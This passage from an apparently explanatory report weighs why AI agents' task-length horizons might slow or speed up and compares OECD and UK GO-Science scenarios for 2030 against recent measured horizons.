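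Progress may also slow because there is too little feedback for training models on work that no program can check. AISI notes that the effects of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. The experts it interviewed in 2025 also named unreliability, trouble with messy environments, a lack of original ideas and the inability to keep learning on the job as obstacles. AISI mainly chose experts who believed that enlarging today's language models could be enough to automate most mental work, so these concerns do not come mainly from skeptics.

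Some of those limits were still visible in mid-2026, when research agents ran hundreds of experiments but wrote papers about weak ideas. But a shortage of feedback might not show up in AISI's cyber trend, because every task in the narrow suite has an answer that a program can check. The measured horizon could keep doubling while agents made little progress on work that a program can't check.

### Why growth could speed up

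AI could shorten the time it takes to develop better AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes a loop in which each generation of agents helps to train the next and each cycle takes less time. The best evidence that this loop has begun is METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to its use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

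Whitfill and colleagues assume no such loop in their main model. Progress in algorithms there depends on compute for experiments and not on the amount of research labour, so a million extra AI researchers would change nothing without more computers. If labour is also a bottleneck, their forecast is too slow. According to GO-Science, human decisions will delay an otherwise automated laboratory unless agents learn to produce original ideas and do work that is hard to check.

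Even a small acceleration has large effects if it continues. In the OECD paper's fastest scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work by 2030, and each doubling of the horizon comes 10% faster than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach the same level in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

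The dates vary so much because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 70 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon in less than six years. No real process can follow such a curve for long, so the predicted dates depend on both how strong the acceleration is and when it stops.

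Cheaper computing is another reason to expect faster growth. Hobbs and colleagues report that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Better algorithms have had a larger effect. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from Zero Energy, where the median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the whole saving came from cheaper tokens, the same money would buy about 2.6 times as many. That would lengthen the horizon by about 80%, based on the relation AISI found between 2.5 and 50 million tokens. But the newer model also finished in about a third of the time, so much of the saving may come from more efficient work. Cheaper tokens would not change the horizon AISI measures at a fixed token limit,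 but they would widen the gap between that horizon and the one a user can afford.

### Official scenarios for 2030

Because there are arguments on both sides, governments have mostly published sets of scenarios instead of single forecasts. The OECD paper has four. GO-Science, working with AISI and the UK's technology department, groups its five scenarios into three trajectories for AI ability. Neither document gives probabilities for its scenarios.

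| Course of progress | OECD paper: tasks AI can do in 2030 | GO-Science: tasks AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Hours of human work | No such scenario |
| Slows | Hours or days, if well defined | Days, in fields where software can check the result |
| Continues | About a month, for many professional tasks on a computer | A month or longer |
| Accelerates | Broad goals that AI can revise by itself | Any length |

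The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its scenarios and forecasts partly on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to its foreword. The Irish Examiner writes that the report projects the length of tasks AI agents can complete to double every seven months, reaching several days by 2030.

The documents use the time horizon cautiously. Hobbs and colleagues do not extend it past one month, because they assume it stops being a useful measure at that point. They define a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. A working month is about 160 hours. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it would take more than a year to grow from 160 hours to 730. GO-Science treats METR's data as one source among many and says its own faster scenarios are not simple extrapolations from any benchmark.

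GO-Science also gives figures that imply a shorter doubling time than the seven months it cites. It reports that the 50% horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but even the low end of METR's range, 5 hours, implies a doubling time of under four months.

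On task length, the OECD scenarios are already out of date. They use information up to October 2025, when GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. If the first doubling took seven months from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the slowing, continuing and accelerating scenarios all give a horizon of between 7 and 9 hours by September 2026. Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours in April, and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra in September was about 40 hours. In GO-Science's slowest trajectory, AI completes tasks of several days by 2030. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that level on software tasks three months after the document came out.

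The slower scenarios as a whole remain possible, because they also describe how well AI learns on the job, deals with people and handles open-ended work. An agent could match the 2030 figure for software tasks and still fall short on all three. But a planner who wants a cautious estimate of task length should no longer use the low end of either document.
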